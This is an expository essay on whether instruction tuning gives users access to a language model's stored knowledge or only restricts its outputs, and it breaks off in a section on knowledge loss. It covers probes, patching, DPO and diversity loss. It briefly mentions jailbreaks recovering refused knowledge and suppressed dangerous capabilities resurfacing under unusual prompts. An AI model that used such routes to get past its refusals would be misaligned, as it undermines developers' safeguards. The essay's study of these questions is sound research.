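# Does instruction tuning give users access to what a language model knows, or only restrict what it says?

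## What instruction tuning does, and what it means for knowledge to be latent

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a language model built to continue text into one that answers requests. Every mainstream chat assistant has undergone it. The model already stores a great deal by then, because a much longer first phase of training covered a large share of the public web, along with books and code. People disagree about what instruction tuning does with that content. Some hold that it gives ordinary users a way to reach and direct what the model stores. Others hold that it mainly filters the outputs and leaves capabilities and tendencies unchanged. A third view is that it selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant, from the many that a text predictor can imitate. Testing any of these views requires defining "stored" and "reach" carefully and knowing something about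 the tools for looking inside a model.

### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary typically contains between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). A program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In training, the model predicts each next token in text that people have already written. The training procedure adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model.

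That objective doesn't reward answering questions. Suppose someone types "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester?" into a base model. On the web, such questions often appear in quiz lists, so the model may well continue with "Which band was once called On a Friday? Which singer was born Farrokh Bulsara?" The answer, Oasis, could still be in its weights. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described a similar case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, an early base model, might bring up the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were text on a random web page. InstructGPT, the tuned version, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

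A base model can still answer a question if an answer is the natural continuation of the prompt. In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rpglover64 (2023) asked how the ability to follow instructions develops during tuning. Jozdien replied that GPT-3 already had this ability. Given a bare question-and-answer layout, the base model answered and then went on to write new questions. Jozdien saw no qualitative change in the tuned model, but rpglover64 was less sure. Jozdien's observation fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pre-training and that tuning teaches it which format to use.

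### The stages of post-training

Post-training is everything developers do after the base model is finished. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is the strict meaning of "instruction tuning". The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses. InstructGPT needed roughly 13,000 such demonstrations, by Barolo's account, and modern systems often use millions. The procedure adjusts all the weights, so it does not confine the change to a thin outer layer, even if the change turns out to be small.

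Supervised tuning trains a model to imitate examples, and the model can copy the steps in them without learning to judge when each step is needed. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a model fine-tuned on thousands of expert traces in which a person searched, found the results thin, searched again and only then answered. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

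Preference training adds learning from comparisons between answers. In the original version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this method for InstructGPT and reports that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pre-training.

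Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model. It works on triples of a request q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, as *WildTrace* (2026) sets out. For each answer it compares the probability under the current model, π, with the probability under a frozen copy from the start of the stage, π₀, and reduces the quantity

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|q)/π₀(y⁺|q) − log π(y⁻|q)/π₀(y⁻|q) ] ),

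where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. Only the gap between the two answers counts. The model can widen it by making the good answer likelier, or by making the bad one less likely, and the second route matters for anyone who suspects that tuning mostly suppresses.

The last common stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. The model writes attempts, a program checks whether the sum is right or the code passes its tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the checker as a fixed rule that either gives a reward or doesn't, rather than a learned model of human preferences. In principle, the model can find methods that weren't in any demonstration. But in Verma's own runs, on a handful of graphics processors, first-attempt accuracy rose by about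 two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

Developers combine these stages differently. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) lists the published checkpoints for several open models. OLMo 2 went through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a further alignment stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes separate versions of one base model, "Instruct" for conversation and "Think" for explicit reasoning, each trained with all three stages. The developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

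Most published "instruct" models have had several kinds of training, and comparing such a model with its base measures the combined effect. A paper that reports an effect of instruction tuning has therefore often shown only an effect of post-training as a whole. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B that had only supervised tuning. Laubrock tracks the change from checkpoint to checkpoint, which is possible only where developers release the checkpoints. The prompt format can also distort the comparison. Tuned models are trained on a chat template, which puts special markers around the user's and the assistant's turns, and base models are not, so giving each model its usual format mixes the effect of the format with the effect of the training. Laubrock therefore bases the main comparison on an identical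 plain prompt.

### Four states of a fact

The Boardwalk gig is an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes what a model stores from what it can recall. The fact might be in any of four states.

The model might not have stored the fact, perhaps because the training text never mentioned the gig or because the model was too small to retain it. The model can still guess, and a lucky guess looks exactly like knowledge, but changing the prompt can't retrieve a fact the model hasn't stored.

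A model might store the fact about the gig but not give it in answer to any question. Calderon and colleagues test for storage by feeding the model the encyclopedia passage that mentions the gig, cut off just before the name. A model that fills in the name has encoded the fact, meaning that some test shows the fact is stored. This doesn't help users, because someone who already has the passage has little need for the model.

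A model may also state a fact only when the user supplies worked examples, has it reason at length before answering, or disguises the request. Or it may have learned to refuse a question whose answer it stores. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, distinguish two ways to get the information despite a refusal. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around the refusal, restores "generative access", meaning that the model writes the answer. A researcher who reads the information from the model's internal numbers has "representational access", which doesn't require the model to write anything.

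In the remaining state, the user asks which band it was and the model answers Oasis.

Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model stores but does not express when asked an ordinary question. It includes facts that the model states only with special prompting and facts that no known prompt brings out. A fact can move from the second group to the first when someone finds a better prompt. Whether a fact is latent also depends on the question. A model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say who played their first gig at the Boardwalk, because its training text mostly gave the fact in one order.

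### Usable handles and restriction

A usable handle is a way for an ordinary user to reliably reach and direct the model's content on any topic by asking in plain language. An experiment would have to find four things to show that tuning provides one.

- A plain request suffices. The user types the Boardwalk question and needs no worked examples, no special layout and no idea of what the training text looked like.
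- It works on topics absent from the tuning data. If the tuning set was full of pop trivia, a correct answer about Oasis may show only that the model learned pop trivia. A correct answer about medieval drainage law, from a model whose tuning set had nothing on law or drains, is much better evidence.
- The instruction selects which content comes out, and in what form. "Name the band", "name the city" and "put the answer in a French headline" should each get a different and fitting response. A model that meets every mention of the Boardwalk with the same paragraph on Oasis has a habit, and the user is not directing anything.
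- The result is reliable. Calderon and colleagues set a strict bar for saying that a model knows a fact: it must pass four questions, two in each direction and in different wordings, with more than half of its gradable answers to each one correct. A handle might reasonably have to clear less than that, but if the answer changes with the wording, the user cannot depend on it.

A model can pass some of these and fail others, so "does tuning give access?" need not have a yes-or-no answer.

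Restriction means making some outputs less likely while the content stays in the model. All training makes some outputs less likely, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. If tuning makes "Oasis" a likely continuation of the Boardwalk question, it makes another quiz question less likely, which is no loss to users. The cases worth arguing over are those where the tuned model still has the content but has become less likely to give it in response to any ordinary request. Establishing this requires measuring the drop in the output and showing, by some method other than asking the model, that the content is still there. The second measurement is needed because a model that has lost the content is not restricted in this sense.

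The same round of instruction tuning can also give users access to what a model knows about pop history while restricting what it says about another subject.

### Reading and changing a model's internal states

The other route usually runs through hidden states. A model processes text in layers, often several dozen, and at each layer it holds a hidden state for every token position, which is a list of numbers, typically thousands long. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the hidden state as a shared channel that each component reads from and adds its output to, so information from an early layer can persist to the end. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Feed-forward blocks, which sit between them, transform the state at each position separately and seem to play a large part in retrieving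 facts. The model computes the next token from the last position's state after the final layer. When researchers can identify the components that carry out a task and the links between them, they call the set a circuit.

A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to hidden states. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on many true and false statements, records the hidden state h for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b separates the true statements from the false. The researcher then tests whether the score also separates statements left out of the fitting. As a precaution, the researcher can fit the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels. If that probe does nearly as well, the first probe's success may be due to its flexibility.

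In Laubrock's study, six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts had been written by a human or an AI. Probes of the models' hidden states separated the two groups of texts well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity (d′, which is zero at chance) by 0.34 on average. On another task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes were at or near the ceiling in every model. Several base models answered poorly on this task, and post-training corrected their answers. In both tasks the information was in the hidden states, and post-training mainly changed how it reached the answer.

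Steering changes a model's hidden states, whereas probes only read them. The researcher picks a direction in the space of hidden states, adds a multiple of it to the model's states as it runs, and checks whether the answers change. The direction might be the average state for true statements minus the average for false ones. If the answers shift towards "true" as the multiple grows, the direction has some effect on the output.

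Causal patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run. Du and colleagues use pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They run the model on each statement and record its hidden states. Then they run the false statement again, but replace the state at one layer and position with the one from the true run. If the odds of the answer "TRUE" against "FALSE" jump, the answer depends on information in that state. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where that information is. Researchers can also patch states from a base model into its tuned version, or the reverse.

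The interventions are needed because a successful probe shows only that information can be read from the hidden states, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues caution, among other things, that the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the property, or that the information may be left over from earlier processing and never used again. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction even though probes found little information about the count there.

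One way to check is to remove what the probe found. The researcher replaces h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which deletes the part of the state along the probe's direction, and measures how the output changes. A clear drop in performance suggests that the model used that information, provided the deletion did not damage something else. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

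## The view that tuning opens the model's knowledge to its users

The idea that tuning gives people access to what a model already stores goes back to a Google experiment. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) further trained a base model with 137 billion weights on 62 existing language datasets, rewritten as plain instructions with ten wordings for each dataset. They called the result FLAN.

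Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and tested each type on a version of FLAN that had not been tuned on it. So the version tested on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, had not been tuned to answer questions from memory. The base model got 18.4% of these questions right without examples, and 55.1% when the prompt included ten solved ones. FLAN got 55.0% without examples. Ten solved questions don't contain the answers to the rest, so the base model must have stored those answers already. The 18.4% is probably too low, though, because Wei and colleagues used prompts optimised for GPT-3 without adapting them to their own model.

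Tuning helped much less on tasks that already consisted of continuing text. FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which involve finishing a sentence. This makes sense if the base model's main trouble was with the form of the request.

OpenAI then tried something similar on the requests its customers were sending. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and used their work to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

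The small model can't have won by storing more knowledge. But people's preferences depend on tone, relevance and layout as well as facts, and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The preference comparison is good evidence that people lose a lot when a model doesn't respond to the request, but much weaker evidence about how much stored knowledge tuning made available to users.

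In its 2022 announcement, OpenAI suggested thinking of tuning as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that people struggled to draw out by prompting. It reasoned that tuning used too little compute and data to teach the model much. This argument is weak by itself, since a short course of training can still add something new.

Researchers still describe tuning this way. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as activating latent abilities. Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training, gives the fullest recent version in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in Interconnects. He compares the base model to the chassis and engine a Formula 1 team starts the season with. The team then finds most of its speed through aerodynamics and other adjustments. Lambert's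 group raised the average score of one open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 while keeping most of the pre-training unchanged.

Lambert nevertheless rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, because post-training can change how a model reasons as well as its style. Lambert also grants that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. FLAN's results on SQuAD, which asks questions about a supplied passage, show this difficulty. The base model scored 50.2 even with worked examples, while FLAN scored 79.5 without any. Either the examples failed to bring out an ability the base model already had, or tuning had taught the model something about reading passages.

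### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for access runs as follows, with the question that tests each step.

- **The base model already stores the content.** The TriviaQA result supports this for facts. For skills, it matters whether tuning turns up circuits that were already there or puts other components to the task.
- **Plain requests to a base model mostly miss that content.** The test is how little anyone has to add to a base model before it answers. This premise was safer in 2021 than it is now. Lambert told Understanding AI that developers have started putting questions with responses into the pre-training data.
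- **After tuning, plain requests reach it.** Here one needs to know how much of what a tuned model stores it gives when asked, and what becomes of content that developers have trained it not to give.
- **They reach it on topics absent from the tuning data.** This depends on whether a model learns how to be asked separately from what it knows.
- **So tuning supplied a general means of access.** A demanding test of "general" is whether users can also ask a model to report on and direct its own internal states.

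The early evidence on unfamiliar topics is weaker than it looks. FLAN's tests used types of task that were held out of tuning, but they did not hold out subjects. Ouyang and colleagues came closer by testing InstructGPT on French and computer code, both rare in its tuning data. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. But the researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the point and did not count successes. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages.

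### Why prompting a base model is a poor substitute

Holders of the access view argue that tuning is useful even if ten examples get as much out of the base model, because most people can't write the prompt. To give GPT-3 a fair chance, two InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put in front of a request that would make the model follow it, and they kept the version that scored best with their reward model. The contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

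The prompt also has to change with the task. Ten solved trivia questions don't help someone who wants a translation, and a person who can't solve any examples can't supply them. Examples don't give the user a reliable way to ask for a different form of answer, either. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did, though it followed them less well when a request combined several.

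One objection, which Jozdien argued in the LessWrong thread that rpglover64 started, is that a good enough prompt could bring a base model close to InstructGPT, especially a "soft prompt", which is a string of numbers that a training procedure optimises in place of words. Wei and colleagues had tried soft prompts on their base model and on FLAN. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, soft prompts fitted to 32 examples brought the base model to 52.4%, barely above chance, and FLAN to 83.0%. With the full training set, the scores were 82.0% and 91.7%. So Jozdien was partly right, but raising the base model to 82.0% took a training run and a large set of labelled examples, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

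### The objection that tuning teaches only the format

Kung and Peng (2023) made the main early challenge in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*. They tuned a model with 770 million weights on over 800 tasks, each with a written definition. For comparison, they trained and tested the same model with the meaning removed from the definitions. Classification tasks kept only the list of permitted labels, and free-text tasks had no definitions. The scores were almost the same. In another version, they gave the model worked examples with wrong answers in the right format, which also made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task.

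They then looked at where the improvement came from. With one training item per task, the share of classification answers that used a permitted label rose from 27% to 97%, and accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%, roughly the 42.6% expected from picking a permitted label at random. The model had apparently learned to reply with a permitted label but almost nothing about which label was correct.

This objection is a serious problem for claims based on classification scores, but not for those based on TriviaQA, which has no short list of answers to guess from. If learning the format is enough to make a model name the right person or city, then it does give access to that fact. The objection mainly threatens the claim that users can direct the model, because they can't direct a model that ignores what their instructions mean. Even on classification, accuracy reached 52% with 200 training items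 per task, which is more than guessing explains.

Two controls in FLAN's experiments are relevant to the objection. The fairer one was tuned and tested with only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. It averaged 47.0 on four types of unfamiliar task, about eight points below the 55.2 of the version tuned with full instructions. The other control, tuned on bare inputs and outputs, averaged 37.3, but this comparison is less fair because Wei and colleagues tested it with instructions, which it had never seen in tuning.

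Kung and Peng gave a better reply themselves when they tested Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. When they removed the task definitions at test time, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so Alpaca made some use of what the definitions said. They also noted that they had not studied models trained with human feedback or models above 7 billion weights, and that models might already understand instructions to some extent before tuning. Size may matter a good deal, since tuning made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

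A more recent result gives Kung and Peng only weak support. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned newer models on instructions with missing, shuffled or misspelled words. A Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 66.0 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training on only damaged instructions, and 65.8 after training on clean ones. But the untuned model also scored 65.8. Each question came with five worked examples, so the untuned model hardly needed tuning to do well. Most of the damaged instructions were also still readable.

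### Whether tuned models obey what the instruction says

A cleaner test keeps the question and the answer format fixed and changes only what the user wants. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, did this with tuned Qwen3.5 models of five sizes. They first asked each model to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, and then asked it to choose a wrong option. Their failure rate is

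P(the model gives the correct answer when told not to | it gives the correct answer when asked for it),

so it counts only questions that the model can answer. A model that had learned nothing but the format would go on giving the correct letter.

The smallest models mostly chose the correct option even when instructed to avoid it. The model with 0.8 billion weights failed in this way on 95.7% of questions in a reading test for middle-school students and 79.8% of a set of school science questions. With 27 billion weights, the failure rates were 4.2% and 0.5%. Choosing letters at random would produce a failure rate of about 25%, so the largest model must have been using both the instruction and its knowledge of the answer. The model with 9 billion weights failed on 25.1% of the reading questions, which could reflect either partial obedience or confusion.

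| Weights | Reading test | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 92.1% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.1% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.1% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 0.5% |

This is the best answer so far to the worry that tuned models respond only to format, at least for larger models. It doesn't show that tuning made the models follow the instructions, because Farajidizaji and Raina didn't test the base models. The models also didn't always follow them. When asked for double the answer to arithmetic problems from the MultiArith set, the largest model gave the undoubled answer 17.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the model with 9 billion weights. Wording also mattered, especially for the mid-sized models.

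*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports similar unreliability in 20 tuned models, whose ability to follow simple instructions varied with whether the answer options were labelled with letters, numbers or Roman numerals. Giving the models three worked examples reduced this variation in only 12 of them.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found a possible cause. They trained models on facts in which each kind of relation, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, always appeared in the same grammatical pattern. The models completed familiar patterns correctly even when antonyms had reversed the meaning, but did much worse when the same facts appeared in a pattern from another subject. Because the researchers deliberately made the sentences vague about the relation, the experiment shows that models can learn to rely on grammatical patterns,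 but not how often ordinary tuning teaches them to.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in finished models. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy fell from 0.69 with templates they labeled familiar to 0.36 with those they labeled unfamiliar. However, they counted a template as familiar for a tweet if the model had already judged that tweet correctly with it, so some of the drop comes from how they sorted the templates.

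Tuning can also create habits that interfere with what users ask for. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects requests that conflict with common training conventions, such as answering ten questions and getting exactly five right, or giving advice from several perspectives without a list. It traces the difficulty of avoiding lists to tuning data whose writers had to use bullet points or separate paragraphs for such answers. In these cases the model has the content, but tuning has made one form of answer harder to get.

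## The view that tuning only restricts what the model says

People who think tuning only restricts a model usually start from the idea that a base model is a simulator. The best-known statement of this idea is *Simulators* (2022), an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus published before ChatGPT came out. Janus describes a base model as able to continue any opening, whether that leads to a solicitor's letter or a wrong answer in a pub quiz. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. A failed exam is evidence of what the student knows, not of a flaw in the laws of physics. On this view, a wrong answer from a base model likewise reflects the character that the prompt set up, and another prompt might set up a character who gets it right.

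Janus gives instruction following no special place, calling it "an exploitable subset" of the patterns in human language. Janus also expects models to have a lot of latent knowledge that their output doesn't show, because training rewards realistic text and real people are often wrong. Prompting a model with a list of correctly answered questions can get it to continue with correct answers, but these aren't guaranteed to be the best it could give.

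*Simulators* doesn't by itself favour restriction over access, because if the right opening text is hard to find, a training stage that supplies it is very useful. The restriction view also claims that tuning leaves the simulator intact and only changes which continuations it produces by default.

### The mask

The popular image of this claim is a monster with a mask. Lambert recounts in *What's With the Shoggoths?* that in December 2022 a user called TetraspaceWest drew GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless creature from a story by H. P. Lovecraft. Beside it, the user drew GPT-3 after human-feedback training as the same creature holding up a small smiley face. A version from February 2023 labelled the body as pre-training, a human face as supervised tuning and the smiley as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

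The drawing suggests that tuning changes little and that something with a nature of its own sits behind the mask. In March 2023 Robert_AIZI, a LessWrong user, asked whether there was any evidence of a real identity behind the mask, or whether it could just be a pile of masks. The writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. The restriction view requires only a predictor that could still produce the other characters, not a hidden identity. The view that tuning selects and refines one of those characters makes the same assumption.

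The forum post *No, really, it predicts next tokens* states a simpler version of this view. Its author, who says they are not an expert, expects fine-tuning mainly to change the probabilities of masks, or personas, that the base model could already adopt. The author adds that if tuning suppresses dangerous capabilities, those are the ones most likely to go unnoticed until an unusual prompt brings them out. One commenter objected that a fine-tuned model no longer predicts text even on familiar material, and called it "a reassembly of the features into a different arrangement". Deciding between these two views requires looking inside models before and after tuning.

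### Skills that survive under a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, did this with small models whose skills they had chosen. In one experiment they trained a model to count how often a given letter appeared in a string. The letter was nearly always *a*, and was *b* only once in a thousand times. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b* on strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could succeed by learning to count *b*, or by counting *a* as before and adding one. It apparently did the second, because it did well only on strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*. Its accuracy when asked to count *a* fell sharply during the same fine-tuning.

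The model's answers no longer showed the original skill. But when Jain and colleagues trained it with a small learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) and then deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting *a* and got worse at the new task. A linear probe could also still read the number of *a*'s from the model's hidden states. They call the small added part a wrapper.

They also took a model that had learned to write simple English stories with plot twists and tuned it to stop writing twists. Afterward, 12% of its stories had a twist, the same share as for a model that had never seen twists in pre-training. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% for the other model. After 300 steps the shares were 69% and 44%, and by step 3,000 the other model had caught up. The tuned model had evidently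 kept something that helped it relearn twists quickly. The 12% figure comes from one of three tuning methods, and the simplest method left twists in 44% of stories.

These results support the restriction view for light tuning of small models. A larger learning rate sometimes changed more of the underlying computation, and the wrappers appeared where the tuning data offered a shortcut. When *b* had been common in pre-training, the tuned model seemed to rely more on its existing ability to count *b*, which is closer to the access view.

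In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO, a form of preference training, to GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The model's average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The researchers had already found neurons that push the output towards swear words and insults. DPO barely changed any of the model's weights, including those of the toxic neurons, but many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the hidden states so that these neurons became less active. When the researchers made seven of them easier to activate, by multiplying their input weights by ten, the score went back up to 0.458.

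This explanation was incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set toxic neurons in four untuned models to the activity levels they had after DPO. Doing this for the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium but only 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the effect came from slight shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, including increased activity in some that counteract toxicity. DPO therefore did more than reduce the activity of a few toxic neurons, although the weights again hardly changed.

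Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small and spread out because preference training usually penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Ordinary fine-tuning typically has no such penalty, which might explain why Jain and colleagues found changes concentrated in a few places.

### What a penalty for drifting allows

The penalty also gives the restriction view a mathematical argument. Suppose training tries to maximise the average reward minus b times the average of log(p/p_base), where p is the tuned model's probability for an answer and p_base is the base model's. The best possible tuned model is then

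p(y|x) = p_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/b) / Z(x).

Here x is the request, y is a complete answer, and r(x,y) is the reward for giving that answer to that request. The weight of the penalty is b, so a large b keeps the tuned model close to the base model. Z(x) is the sum of p_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/b) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

The formula holds because, at the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. So r − b·log(p/p_base) must be the same for every answer, and solving for p gives the formula. DPO uses this relation in reverse, treating the log of the ratio between the tuned and starting probabilities as the reward, as Yang and colleagues explain.

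Training that reaches this optimum only reweights answers, so no reward can raise an answer to which the base model gives zero probability. Language models give practically every string some probability above zero, so this limit rules out almost nothing and is not strong support for the restriction view. Rare answers do need a large reward advantage to become likely. An answer with a probability of one in a billion needs an advantage of about 21b to reach 50%.

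Suppose a base model continues the Boardwalk question with "Oasis" 1% of the time and otherwise writes more quiz questions, so the odds of "Oasis" are 1 to 99. If "Oasis" has a reward advantage of 5b over everything else, the formula multiplies these odds by e⁵, or about 148. The new odds are 148 to 99, so the tuned model answers "Oasis" about 60% of the time.

Suppose also that the base model responds to an angry message with abuse 60% of the time, and that abuse gets a reward 5b lower than the other responses. Tuning divides the odds of 60 to 40 by the same 148, so the rate of abuse falls to about 1%.

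The same operation therefore made a fact easy to find and abuse rare. Whether that counts as access or restriction depends on which answers the reward favours and what the user wanted, so we can't settle the dispute from the formula.

A variation on the Boardwalk example shows how tuning could give access to a fact without teaching it. Suppose the base model's 1% consists of 0.8% "Oasis" and 0.2% "The Smiths", and the reward favours any band's name by 5b, right or wrong. Tuning raises "Oasis" to 48% and "The Smiths" to 12%. The reward contained no information about who played at the Boardwalk, so the four-to-one preference for Oasis came entirely from the base model.

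The argument also covers less of real tuning than it seems to. It describes the best solution to the training problem, which actual training may not reach. It concerns only outputs, so a model could match the formula whether or not tuning rearranged its circuits. The penalty also typically compares the model with its state after supervised tuning, so p_base would be the wrong starting point. Supervised tuning has no such penalty. It pushes the model towards the demonstrations however unlikely they were under the base model, and only short training and small updates keep the model close to the base model.

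### Losses of variety

Reweighting can exaggerate mild preferences. If raters prefer one of two good poems by 2b, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about seven. Something like this seems to happen in practice, although penalised preference training is not the only cause.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion weights. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, giving 7 slightly more often than other numbers. The tuned models gave 7 much more often, and Meta's own tuned version gave it most of the time.

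The same predictability made the tuned models worse at games. In hide and seek, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. Perfectly random hiding would win about 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-weight base model won 75.5%, a version with only supervised tuning won 53.1%, and Meta's tuned version won 31.0%.

West and Potts also held four poetry contests, each with 15 poems by the base model and two tuned ones. Human judges picked a base model's poem as the most original in all four contests, but never picked one as the most pleasant. Their overall preferences matched pleasantness more than originality, so training on human preferences could plausibly make poems more pleasant and more alike. Four contests are not much evidence, though, and the study used simple prompts, so it doesn't show whether a better prompt would restore a tuned model's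 variety.

In a larger follow-up, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) identified where in post-training variety is lost. They collected 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

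| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Supervised tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both full versions, and since it has no drift penalty, the reweighting formula can't explain that loss. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data. The demonstrations for Think came from two other models, while those for Instruct came from several sources. Instruct also started from Think's supervised checkpoint and regained some variety in its own supervised stage. Turning off Think's explicit reasoning did not restore the variety.

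Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On a set of school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, and the tuned Think version was right 93% of the time. Yet every version solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Tuning therefore made the model reliable at solving problems it could nearly all solve already, which is part of giving users access to what it knows. On a test of following exact formatting instructions, however, 83% of the drop in variety remained when the researchers counted only correct answers.

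The trade-off is sharpest in creative writing. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about seven distinct ones, while 16 from either fully tuned version amounted to fewer than three. An AI judge still preferred the tuned versions' stories in more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's. Tuning therefore helps a user who wants one good story but not one who wants 16 different ideas, who is better off with the base model.

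*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction tuning can also make models worse at adapting to a pattern of answers shown in the prompt. In all ten comparisons for the Gemma and Qwen families, the tuned models' probabilities were a poorer guide to how often answers were right than the base models' probabilities. These losses don't seem inevitable. Models tuned with a different method, designed to preserve a range of answers, predicted answers better than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons on unfamiliar multiple-choice tasks and tied in the other.

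### Losses of knowledge

If tuning erases facts, the claim that it *only* restricts is wrong. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) made an early case that it does in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. Llama 2 models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual answers, as graded by GPT-4, than models fully tuned on up to 326,000 examples.

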